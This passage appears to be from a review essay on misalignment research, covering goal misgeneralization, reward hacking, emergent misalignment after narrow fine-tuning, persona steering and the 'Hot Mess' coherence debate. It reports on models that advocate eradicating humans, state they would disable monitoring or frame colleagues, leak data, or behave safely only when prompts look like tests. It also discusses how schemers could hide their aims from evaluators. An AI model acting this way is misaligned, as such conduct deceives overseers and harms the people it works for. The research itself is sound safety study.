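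In a comment on the essay, Steven Byrnes replied that a sensible count gives more weight to simple rules. With that weighting, counting no longer implies that networks will fail at addition, but it still leaves a great many simple goals that nobody intended. He also argued that good performance in training does not rule those goals out, because a capable schemer would give the right answers whatever its goal. Byrnes accepted that scheming takes more computation than honesty, which counts somewhat against it, and that the *CoinRun* agents were far from capable of it.

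Another commenter used *CoinRun* to argue against the counting argument. Astronomically many strange rules would have fitted the levels with a few random coins, yet the agent learned the intended one. That is a good point, but the original result matters too. The agent learned a simple rule that nobody wanted when there were no random coins, and a simple rule that people did want when there were some. Neither looks like a random draw from all possible rules, so Belrose and Pope are right that merely counting rules can't predict which one a network will learn. They go too far in saying that training is strongly biased towards the generalizations people want, because *CoinRun* suggests a bias towards ones that are easy to learn, which may or may not be the same. Refuting one argument for scheming also doesn't by itself justify a figure as low as 0.1 percent. They support that figure mainly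 with brief remarks about what networks learn easily, which still needs to be tested by experiment.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, have begun to predict which goals small maze agents will pursue outside training. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular shape and colour, most of them in two stages with a different object in each. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, many of them new to it. A single score for each object predicted which of two the agent would reach more often in about 90 percent of the pairs held back for testing. This consistency suggests that the agents' goals outside training were not arbitrary.

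Those choices also depended on the agent's history. After the second stage, the agent was still drawn to features of the object from the first, even when they no longer earned any reward. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues saw with the yellow gem, so which features count as easy apparently depends on the set-up. Brown and Young could predict much of this from the order of training. They could not have done so by counting possible goals or by having a general faith in training.

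### Goal misgeneralization in language models

Early examples in language models were mild. Google DeepMind (2022) described one in which researchers prompted the model Gopher to evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3 by asking for any missing values. Gopher sometimes asked redundant questions.

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) ran an experiment much closer to CoinRun. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and used reinforcement learning to train small language models on 1,266 of them. The correct answer was always option A, and every rewarded answer was correct. When they shuffled the options in a test of 135 new questions, Llama 3.1 8B chose A 94 percent of the time and its accuracy fell from 82 to 31 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected from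 guessing.

At least some of the models could still do the mathematics. In many cases the written reasoning reached the right number, but the model then chose A. The table gives the percentage of answers in which another language model judged the reasoning right and the choice wrong.

| Model | Trained with shuffled answers | Trained with the answer always at A | After further training with shuffled answers |
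|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 11.4 | 42.7 | 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 5.7 | 65.9 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.0 | 10.1 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 | 29.1 | 11.1 |

These percentages are uncertain. A simpler check, based only on whether the correct number appeared at the end of the reasoning, gave 19 percent instead of 66 for Qwen2.5 3B. But both methods show a large rise in the most affected models. It is encouraging that the larger Qwen models mostly avoided the shortcut, but Llama 3.1 8B did not. All these models are also far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

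Choosing A is also a poorer example of a goal than running right. The *CoinRun* agent needed skill to reach the end of the level, whereas a model needs none to write "A". Choosing A looks more like a habit that overrides the model's skill. But the habit did spread to subjects that were not in the training, such as biology and logic. On 50 questions about such subjects, Qwen2.5 1.5B's share of A answers rose from 27 to 77 percent. Given a choice between a harmful act and honest work, the same model picked the harmful act in 84 percent of samples when it was option A and never when it was option B. This rules out a preference for harm and distinguishes the result from emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model behave badly across many subjects.

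More varied data only partly helped here. After 200 more rounds of training with shuffled answers, some models recovered on mathematics, but two Qwen2.5 1.5B runs still chose A about 84 percent of the time on the other subjects. A developer who retested only mathematics could have missed the extent of the problem.

Other researchers have built models that behave well only in training. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, fine-tuned a small model to answer as one of two characters. "Alice" answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the opposite. The questions under the two labels were identical. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to A questions only. Accuracy rose from 40 to 63 percent on the A questions and fell from 40 percent to zero on the B questions,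 because the training had selected Alice.

In another version, the labels were years. Training on tasks marked 2025 improved the model on those tasks but left it performing badly on tasks marked 2026 and 2027. A developer who kept training on the latest tasks would see good results each year, but the model would still do badly on the next year's tasks. Barzdukas and colleagues wrote the characters themselves and call the models artificial existence proofs. Their results show that reward training can leave such a pattern in place, but not that it would create one.

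IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes models that learned a similar pattern from training in which researchers had planted loopholes. They relied on the style of a prompt, behaving safely when it resembled a test and unsafely when it resembled ordinary use.

Catching a wrong goal in an agent that works on a long task is harder than catching one by shuffling four options. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reviews a proposed safeguard that scores each step of a model's reasoning as well as the final answer. The evidence for it comes mainly from mathematics, where a checker can judge each step separately. That evidence does not show that the method would detect an agent whose steps each look sensible but together serve the wrong goal.

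## Models that take on a villain's voice after narrow fine-tuning

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Jan Betley and colleagues found it by accident after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the model then suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and advocated human eradication in answers unrelated to programming.

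Of the experiments in this debate, the one in which a model fine-tuned on buggy code talked of wiping out humanity comes closest to producing a literal evil overlord. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) reports that a group of experts failed to predict this result in a pre-registered survey. Like those experts, developers who saw no path from buggy code to such talk were wrong about what the model would say. The result doesn't settle whether a model that talks like a villain has a villain's goals, and researchers still disagree about what the training changes.

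### Bad advice in four open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters each. They trained separate versions on medical, legal and security questions, using 5,400 examples per field. Another language model had written subtly harmful answers to the questions, and the people who compiled the answers had filtered out any that were blatantly dangerous. Control versions learned from good answers in the same fields.

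The researchers then asked every version eight open-ended questions, 30 times each. A separate model scored each version's 240 answers from 0 to 100 for alignment (roughly, how well-meaning they were) and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. Versions trained on bad advice gave misaligned answers between 17 and 35 percent of the time. No control gave more than one misaligned answer in 240 (0.42 percent).

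The controls make it clear that the harmful content caused the change, not fine-tuning as such. The rates themselves don't carry over to other models, though. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of thirteen datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and hostility to humans. They measured each change as a share of the room a model had left to get worse:

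change = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

A rise from 60 to 80 percent, for example, counts as 0.5. The average change ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, and larger models were not clearly safer or more susceptible. Ministral lost some of its general ability, so part of its score may reflect mistakes. Qwen3.8's near-zero result may be due to the fine-tuning method, which could adjust the attention parts of only 16 of its 64 layers.

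Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code, the data behind the original discovery. On average, the models gave no misaligned answers to the usual eight questions, but they did become more discriminatory. More generally, two models with the same overall rate of misaligned answers often misbehaved in different ways. Deception rose in every model, and help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons rose least.

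### Finding and strengthening a persona feature

Each layer of a running language model holds a list of several thousand numbers for every token (a word or part of one). No single number means "villain", so researchers look for patterns across the list. They train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list as the sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The dictionaries in this study had 131,000 or 262,000 entries. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers label it by looking at the texts that activate it most. A persona feature is one associated with speaking as a certain kind of character.

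Vetter and colleagues looked for the features behind the bad behaviour in four steps:

1. They gave the same 44 prompts to the version trained on bad advice and to its control, and calculated how much more active each feature was in the first.
2. From the 200 features with the largest increases and the 200 with the largest decreases, they chose about 30 per model by hand, favouring labels that mentioned manipulation, mockery, refusals or jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions).
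3. They strengthened one feature at a time in the control model, which had seen only good advice, by changing its internal activity at every token.
4. They tried several strengths and kept the one that gave the most misaligned answers, as long as no more than 10 percent of the answers were incoherent.

Strengthening a feature, which researchers call steering, is a simple addition:

new activity = old activity + strength × feature direction

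Of the 126 features they chose, 25 made a well-trained model give misaligned answers. The strongest in each model were these:

| Model | Researchers' label for the feature | Misaligned answers when strengthened | Highest rate after training on bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful Jailbreak Persona | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive Gender Morality | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic Praise | 24.6% | 22.9% |
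| Qwen2.5 7B | Machiavellian Strategist | 16.3% | 24.6% |

Turning up the jailbreak feature made Gemma 3 write as a self-described "harmful assistant" and propose cruel plans, although it sometimes added that they were hypothetical. Another feature made Gemma 2 output "One world, one people, all worshipping me".

To check whether any strong change to a model's internal activity would have such effects, the researchers strengthened 50 features picked at random from the same top 200 in each model. The random features' best rates averaged between 0.06 and 0.20 percent, compared with 2.2 to 4.6 percent for the chosen features. The averages for the chosen features are low because most of them had no effect. The researchers report this comparison for the three smaller models but not for Gemma 3, which produced the 62 percent rate.

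Steering could also reduce misalignment. When the researchers weakened the feature behind Gemma 2's demand for worship in versions trained on bad advice, the misalignment rate fell to near 1 percent. In a Llama model trained on bad medical advice, strengthening a feature for the assistant role cut the rate from 22.9 to 1.7 percent.

These interventions are good evidence that the features can cause or suppress a villain's voice, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning on bad advice works through the same features. The features that fine-tuning raised most were not the ones with the strongest effects when steered, and weakening the strongest features in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably undo the harm.

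### Villains in the training text

Vetter and colleagues also investigated where the features come from. They ran a million web documents through the models and ranked them by how strongly each feature responded. The documents near the top included fan pages about fictional villains, stories of domination and submission, first-person accounts of abuse, and blog posts on politics and morals. Features for sarcasm responded to irony on almost any subject.

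The ranking can't establish that the models learned villainy from stories about villains. The companies that made the models have not published their training text, so the researchers used an open collection instead. And although a feature's response to a document shows that the two match, similar documents may not have created the feature.

A more direct test had mixed results. The researchers took the highest-ranking documents, had a model write a suitable question for each, and fine-tuned on the pairs. Training on human-written documents, cleaned up but otherwise unchanged, produced at most 4.6 percent misaligned answers, and in that case 32 percent of the answers were incoherent. When GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers based on the same documents, the misalignment rate in Gemma 3 reached 10.4 percent and most answers were still coherent. Pairs based on randomly chosen documents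 produced a rate of 4.0 percent in the same model.

So the villainous content has some effect, but its form matters too. Nobody yet knows whether it is the question-and-answer layout that matters or the phrasing of model-written text. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing character to the assistant's role instead of creating a new one, in which case a few examples in the right form would be enough to select it. That fits their results, but they did not test it separately.

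*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares four models whose early training differed in what it included about AI. It reports that all four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets, even the one trained on extra material about well-behaved AI. This counts against science fiction about robots as the main source of the villain's voice, since changing what models learn about AI should then have helped. It doesn't count against human villains as the source, and they are far more common in training text.

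### The case against an evil persona

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that the fine-tuned model has learned to give bad answers rather than acquired an evil character. They say it gives bad answers most often when a question resembles those it was trained on, as one would expect of any learned habit.

To test this, they took 822 questions that people had put to chatbots, choosing ones that a model could plausibly answer in an evil way. They measured how far each question lay from the average training question in the model's internal activity before any harmful fine-tuning. The measure was

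distance = 1 − cosine similarity

so two questions that produce activity in the same direction are at distance 0, and unrelated ones are near 1. After fine-tuning, another model scored the answers for evilness from 0 to 100. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73. Before fine-tuning it had been close to zero. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning predicts which questions it will later answer badly.

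The correlation of −0.73 probably overstates how predictable any one answer is. Li and colleagues sorted the questions by distance and averaged the scores in groups of up to 20. They probably calculated the correlation from those averages, after much of the noise had cancelled out. Under simple assumptions, a correlation of about −0.22 between distance and evilness for single questions would become −0.72 for groups of 20. The trend would still be real, but distance would explain only about 5 percent of the variation in evilness between individual questions.

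Their second result doesn't depend on this. They changed the format of the training examples but kept the content. For instance, they turned false advice about blood donation into a Python function that returned the same false answer. This reduced misaligned answers by 52.5 percent on average. If the training had made the model evil in the way a person can become evil, the format of the examples presumably wouldn't have mattered this much.

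Li and colleagues made their most direct argument against the persona explanation by comparing models fine-tuned on insecure code with models that had no harmful training but were either told to be evil or shown eight examples of evil answers. If fine-tuning merely gave a model a villain's persona, they reasoned, all three groups should behave alike. The table gives the correlation between distance and evilness for each group.

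| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Told to be evil | Shown eight evil answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | +0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | +0.77 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.84 | +0.69 | +0.72 |

Li and colleagues stress the averages, which are −0.75 for fine-tuning and only −0.08 for the instruction to be evil. But the second average is near zero largely because the values for Olmo and Gemma cancel out. Olmo shows the same pattern when it is told to be evil as when it is fine-tuned. The comparison works well for two or three of the models and fails for one.

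Li and colleagues have good evidence against a complete switch, in which the model becomes a villain whatever the subject, but they have not shown that persona features play no part. The correlation they found with distance is compatible with a villainous character that comes out more strongly on subjects close to the fine-tuning data. Vetter and colleagues changed the features directly and saw the voice change with them, which the distance results do not explain. However, they tested only eight questions, so they could not have noticed how the effect fades with distance.

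### Why the broad change is easier to learn

Neither account explains why a model trained on bad medical advice doesn't just learn to give bad medical advice. Soligo and colleagues found that a model can learn only that, but they had to add a penalty for drifting away from the original model's behaviour elsewhere. Without the penalty, training produced the broad change.

The broad version, which gives harmful answers on any subject, had a lower loss than the narrow version, which gives them only about medicine, and it withstood disturbances to the network better. It also had more influence on how the model handled ordinary text like that in its original training data. A plausible explanation is that giving harmful answers on any subject takes one adjustment along a direction the model already uses a great deal, whereas limiting them to medicine also requires the model to recognise the subject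 and suppress harmful answers on all others. The same tendency of training to find whatever is easy to learn seems to explain why the *CoinRun* agent went to the right instead of to the coin.

Soligo and colleagues also report that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets converge on the same internal direction for misalignment. Li and colleagues challenged this by including data in other formats. In Olmo, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were very similar (0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical), but the directions for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical direction from the model trained on bad medical advice cut its misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, but removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3 percent. A developer who relied on removing one universal "evil direction" as a safety control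 could therefore make a model worse.

Models fine-tuned in different ways may still share some internal components. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that three of the five highest-ranked attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) were in the same location in every misaligned model. However, heads in the same location may have different functions.

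### One villain, several, or none

In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 32B, each on one of six kinds of harmful data. They then asked each version whether it better fitted the description of a well-behaved AI or a misaligned one. Versions trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice chose the misaligned AI 96 to 100 percent of the time. Versions trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice always chose the well-behaved one, although the security and legal versions were among the most harmful of the six.

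The researchers also showed each version one of its own answers beside an alternative and asked which it would be more likely to give. The financial version picked its own very harmful answers 99 percent of the time, while the insecure-code version did so only 14 percent of the time. Different training data had evidently produced different characters, if "character" is the right word. Asking a model whether it is misaligned can therefore reveal some kinds of bad training but not others.

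In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) think that harmful fine-tuning often breaks down the model's ordinary assistant character without putting a villain in its place. They asked models "Who are you?" a hundred times. Before fine-tuning, the replies fell into one or two groups. After most kinds of harmful fine-tuning, they fell into many more, and few named the model's actual maker. By contrast, *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that fine-tuning can produce coherent and persistent changes of character that leave general abilities intact.

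Whether a model takes on a villain's voice or just becomes incoherent seems to depend on the model. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), GPT-4o scored 99.5 out of 100 for coherence before training on insecure code and 95.8 afterwards. Qwen3 fell from 98.8 to 51.2, but training it on secure code instead lowered its score even further, to 45.6. A breakdown like Qwen3's can't be a sign of villainy, since harmless data had the same effect.

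Jeremiah Giordani offers a simpler explanation, that bad training erodes the good behaviour developers had added earlier. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) compares three versions of a Qwen model: before it was trained as an assistant, after that training, and after further training on insecure code. Giordani measured the probability each version assigned to the reply "I wish I could kill humans who are dangerous to me". The assistant assigned it a low probability, while the other two assigned similar and much higher ones. But the erosion and persona explanations could both be true. A model that has not learned to be an assistant will continue a story in almost any voice, including a villain's, and Vetter and colleagues saw features for refusing and for being an assistant weaken as the villainous features strengthened.

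Erosion alone also does not easily explain a control experiment from the original discovery. Betley and colleagues trained models on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching. Those models did not appear to become broadly misaligned. Giordani found that the two kinds of example pushed the network's weights in different and sometimes opposite directions, even though the answers were identical. The effect of training apparently depended on what the examples implied about the person giving the answers, as the persona account would predict.

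### Whether the voice persists

To count as a goal, the villain's voice would have to steer behaviour reliably, and a stray word in the question should not weaken it. But the voice is far from reliable. When Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens to the end of a question, leaving its meaning essentially unchanged, the average evilness of the answers varied by 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model.

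Further training also removes much of the behaviour. Tagade and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a dataset of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. This harmless material raised the model's average score on four tests of misalignment from 0.03 to 0.49. Training on 2,000 more examples of correct financial advice, or even of general-knowledge questions, lowered the score to between 0.05 and 0.08.

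Some reports of quick recovery are less reliable than they seem. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternated between training models on risky and safe financial advice. Forty safe examples appeared to correct a model and then protect it against more bad advice, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could make the model misaligned again. They also saw no strong change in how their models handled openly harmful requests, which would be odd if the models had taken on a villain's character.

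Fine-tuning that appears to cure misalignment can also hide it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave a misaligned answer when asked what to do when bored on a road trip, but it gave one 8.7 percent of the time when the question was about a fishing trip. In another experiment, they mixed one part insecure code with four parts good conversation. The model passed the standard questions almost perfectly, but 22 percent of its answers were misaligned when it was instructed to lay out its reply as code.

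Training on good examples afterwards worked better. After 10,000 of them, the rate with the code layout was down to 0.41 percent. Dubiński and colleagues also revisited the control in which users ask for insecure code for teaching. GPT-4.1 trained in this way looked harmless under ordinary testing, but gave misaligned answers 7 percent of the time when a question came with a similar note about a class. The researchers suggest that models learn "conditional personas", which appear only when something in the prompt resembles the bad training data. This fits both the persona features and the effect of distance. It would also make testing harder, because testers would have to guess the trigger.

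### Whether it guides actions

Most of this evidence consists of models' answers to questions. *Mind the GAP* (2026) warns that safe text does not guarantee safe tool use, and menacing text may not reliably predict what a model will do either.

Tagade and colleagues also placed models in scenarios where they could disable monitoring or frame a colleague to gain power over a company's resources. After training on unpopular tastes, GPT-4.1 became more likely to say it would do each. However, the models had no tools and could only write what they would do, so the scenarios test stated intentions rather than actions.

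*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) comes closest to a test of conduct. It describes Llama 3.3 70B after fine-tuning on synthetic records of agents using tools. In a simulated workplace, the share of runs in which the model leaked information rose from 4.6 to about 24 percent. Removing the harmful actions from the training records did not change that figure. Blackmail stayed below 3 percent. In tests for scheming against its developers and pretending to share their aims, the model did neither.

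Training directly on benign examples of tool use also raised leaking substantially, and an ordinary public collection of such examples raised it to 7.3 percent, so some of the increase may come from learning to use tools readily rather than from an evil character. The scenario also gave the model a political aim to pursue, so the experiment did not test whether taking on a villain's voice gives a model aims of its own.

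On this evidence, the voice is a tendency that certain contexts bring out, and calling it a goal claims too much. But a tendency can be dangerous in an agent that takes many actions. Suppose that each step of a task has a 35 percent chance of being misaligned, the highest rate that Vetter and colleagues saw after bad advice, and that the steps are independent. The chances over ten steps are

all ten misaligned: 0.35¹⁰ ≈ 0.00003

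at least one misaligned: 1 − 0.65¹⁰ ≈ 0.99

If each step were independent, a plot that needs ten villainous steps in a row would almost never succeed, while a single destructive command would be nearly certain. But a language model continues from what it has already written, so one villainous step makes another more likely. That would make sustained plots more common, though nobody has measured by how much.

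## Do models fail by pursuing a wrong goal or by being inconsistent?

A system with a wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, as the *CoinRun* agent did when it kept running past the coin, while an inconsistent system should fail in different ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of failure in *The Hot Mess of AI* by running language models on the same tasks dozens of times. They found that the longer a model spends on a task, the less consistent its mistakes become. This is the strongest measured support for part of the developers' view, because a model would have to act consistently to pursue a hostile goal.

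The study grew out of an essay by one of its co-authors, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who observed that most work on AI risk assumes that smart machines, unlike people, will not be "a hot mess". He had five people rank 60 animals, famous people, institutions and AI models by intelligence, and six others rank them by coherence, meaning roughly how well their behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to rank lower on coherence. Eleven people's opinions are weak evidence about machines, so the later study measured how models behave.

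### Splitting an error into two parts

Researchers put the same question to a model many times. Bias is the gap between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely the separate answers scatter around their average. If error means the average squared distance from the right answer, then

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

Error-incoherence is therefore the share of the error that comes from inconsistency between runs.

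Suppose a model chooses between a harmful act, scored 1, and a safe one, scored 0, and the safe one is correct. If it chooses the harmful act in all 10 runs, its error is 1 and none of that error is variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. If it chooses the harmful act in 5 of the 10 runs, its error is 0.5. Its average answer is also 0.5, so its squared bias is 0.25 and the other 0.25 of the error is variance. Half the error is variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.5.

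| Harmful choices in 10 runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

In this example, a model that tossed a coin would score only 0.5, although Hägele and colleagues say a value of 1 means that errors are random. A model that made only occasional errors would score near 1.

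The measure is more informative over many questions. Suppose two models each choose harm in 10 percent of all their runs. One always chooses harm on a tenth of the questions and never on the rest, so its error-incoherence is 0. The other chooses harm a tenth of the time on every question, so its error-incoherence is 0.9. Only the first model makes its errors consistently. Consistent errors don't necessarily come from a goal, since a model that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia has just learned a wrong fact.

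### Longer work and less consistent mistakes

In the summer of 2025, the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, an open family of models. All of these can write out their reasoning before answering. Between them, the models answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (57 general subjects) and tried to fix real software in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. They also answered questions about how they would behave if, for example, people wanted to disconnect them.

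The researchers collected at least 30 runs per question or task. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they placed ten different sets of example questions before the real one and collected three answers with each set. Thirty runs gave stable averages over a whole test, but not for any single question. The main results for multiple-choice questions use a logarithmic measure of error, similar to the loss in Karpathy's program, but the squared version showed the same broad pattern.

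In every test, mistakes became less consistent as the reasoning or the series of actions grew longer. Hägele and colleagues call this their most robust finding. For example, when asked a question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers in almost every run. They chose that question because its answers were among the most variable, so it is not typical.

Harder questions generally take more reasoning, so difficulty alone might explain the pattern. To check, the researchers compared runs on the same question, splitting them at the median amount of reasoning. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their mistakes were much less consistent.

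*Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* offers a different explanation for this result. A long chain of reasoning can probably make more of the answer options look plausible than a short one, whichever model is reasoning. Suppose a model is right in 40 percent of both its short and its long runs on a question with four options. If all its wrong answers in the short runs are B, its error-incoherence is 0.4. If its wrong answers in the long runs are spread evenly over B, C and D, its error-incoherence rises to 0.6 with no loss of accuracy. The critique is right that the experiment can't show whether the effect comes from the questions or the models. That limitation matters less for a forecast about agents, because long jobs also tend to offer more ways to go wrong.

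One commenter on the study called its main finding trivially obvious, since models make more mistakes on harder tasks. But a model can make more mistakes without those mistakes becoming less consistent. In the table above, for example, error-incoherence falls as harmful choices become more common.

Raising a model's reasoning budget had a different effect from letting it reason longer on its own. It made answers more accurate and, for every model except Sonnet 4, slightly more consistent. The researchers suspect that the larger budget helps models notice and correct their errors, but the companies do not publish how these settings work.

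Combining several runs also helped, because averaging the answers from *E* runs divides the variance by *E* without changing the bias. For the model that chooses harm half the time, averaging five runs would cut the variance from 0.25 to 0.05 and the error-incoherence from 0.50 to 0.17. This works for answers to questions but is often impractical for agents, because an agent's first attempt may do something irreversible, such as deleting files.

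### Whether larger models are more consistent

The results for model size are mixed. The researchers grouped the MMLU questions by how long one Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger Qwen3 models had less bias and less variance in every group. Variance fell faster than bias on the easy questions, so the remaining mistakes became more consistent. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster, so the remaining mistakes became less consistent, although there were fewer of them. The Gemma 3 family followed a similar pattern, but Llama 3's mistakes did not become less consistent with size on the hardest MMLU questions.

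The study's abstract stressed the settings in which larger models were less consistent. RobertM's LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) called this selective, since larger Gemma 3 models were more consistent in four of the five groups of questions. Another user, David Johnston, replied that RobertM had also been selective, since the comparisons between leading models showed no clear trend. RobertM then toned down his wording. The revised summary by Hägele and colleagues calls the relationship between size and consistency inconsistent, which is a fair description.

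A separate experiment used much smaller networks, with 47,000 to 5 million adjustable numbers. The researchers trained them to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function, then let them run on their own for 2,048 steps. In the larger networks, bias shrank much faster than variance. The researchers concluded that these networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

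RobertM objected that the small networks missed the target because they lacked ability, not because they were aiming at something else. Johnston thought the result was still some evidence that networks learn the right target first. The training data also contained only one target. Unlike *CoinRun*, the bowl offered no rival goal to learn, so the experiment could hardly have produced goal misgeneralization.

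### Would future failures resemble industrial accidents?

Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures "may look more like industrial accidents" than the coherent pursuit of goals nobody trained for. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. If they are right, Ng's comparison with aviation is more persuasive, because engineers already know how to guard against erratic faults with backups and repeated checks.

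Johnston gave the best reason for taking the inference seriously. Many people who worry about AI expect systems to become very capable while their aims remain poorly controlled. Such a system would usually take the best route to its wrong objective, so its failures should be consistent. A system that changed its objective each day would keep undoing its own work. If capable models have low bias and high variance, that counts against the combination of great skill and a wrong aim. Even so, Johnston thought a well-calibrated account would call the study "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable AI.

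The weakness comes mainly from the tasks, most of which had a right answer because bias can't be calculated without one. A chemistry question can show whether a model's errors are consistent, but it gives very little evidence of what the model would aim for with access to a company's payroll. The questions about shutdown came closer to testing a model's goals, but they recorded only stated intentions. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method limits what they can measure about open-ended goals or hidden objectives.

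RobertM complained that the study more or less assumes away deceptive schemers. A co-author replied that a schemer fits the framework easily, because it would consistently bring about an outcome its makers did not want, which counts as bias. That is true of a schemer acting on its real aim. But a capable schemer would hide that aim during a test, so the few errors left to analyse would be genuine mistakes, and it would look friendly and a little erratic.

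The researchers' method can also make consistent behaviour look inconsistent. The example questions changed from run to run, so a model that always reacted the same way to something in them would have added to the variance. The model from the previous section consistently gave harmful answers when a question mentioned fishing, but researchers who varied the setting at random without knowing the trigger would probably have recorded this as noise.

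Another commenter noted that in many games the best strategy is to choose moves at random, as when a poker player bluffs unpredictably. Such skilled play could count as incoherent under this measure if researchers scored the moves rather than the final result.

The inference also leaves out badly chosen objectives. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what people wanted. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks. If the objective is wrong, better training removes the other errors but leaves that one. They therefore recommend relatively more work on poorly specified goals and on reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend.

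Much of the dispute was about the word "coherence". RobertM pointed out that a broken model giving the same output to every question would count as perfectly coherent, and one author agreed. Another author conceded that the term had caused much confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply, especially for superintelligence. The team then revised its summary to say that the measure concerns only errors. A model can succeed reliably at long tasks and still be inconsistent when it fails.

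### Rare failures that always go the same way

An average over many questions can hide a dangerous exception. Suppose a model faces 1,000 situations and chooses harm at random a tenth of the time in each. Its error-incoherence is 0.90. Now suppose that in one of those situations, perhaps the only one in which it could switch off its own monitoring, it chooses harm every time. The figure becomes

(999 × 0.09) ÷ (999 × 0.10 + 1) = 89.91 ÷ 100.9 ≈ 0.89

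The overall figure has barely changed, although this one failure might matter more than all the others combined. A failure that occurs in 1 percent of runs is also easy to miss, since it would appear in a set of thirty runs only 26 percent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰).

Consistent failures also add up in a way that random ones do not. Ten thousand steps, each equally likely to go left or right, typically end about 100 steps from the start, which is as far as 100 steps that all go left. The damage from accidents does not cancel out the way opposite steps do, because deleting a second database does not restore the first. Random failures can therefore do a lot of damage, but they are unlikely to give a model control of anything.

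RobertM imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, and asked why its huge incoherence should reassure him. One of the study's authors replied that this would be a much better position, because any wrong goal would differ between copies of the model and change over time. That is a good answer for a plot that needs many copies or many steps, but it helps less when one action is enough.

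High capability might also make up for inconsistency. As *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* explains, Sohl-Dickstein suggested that the capability a system effectively applies to an objective is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it uses coherently. For example, a hypothetical system with a capability of 100 that uses 30 percent of it coherently applies 30, while one with a capability of 20 that uses 90 percent applies only 18. Similarly, large companies waste a lot of effort on internal conflict but still outcompete well-run corner shops.

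### Newer models

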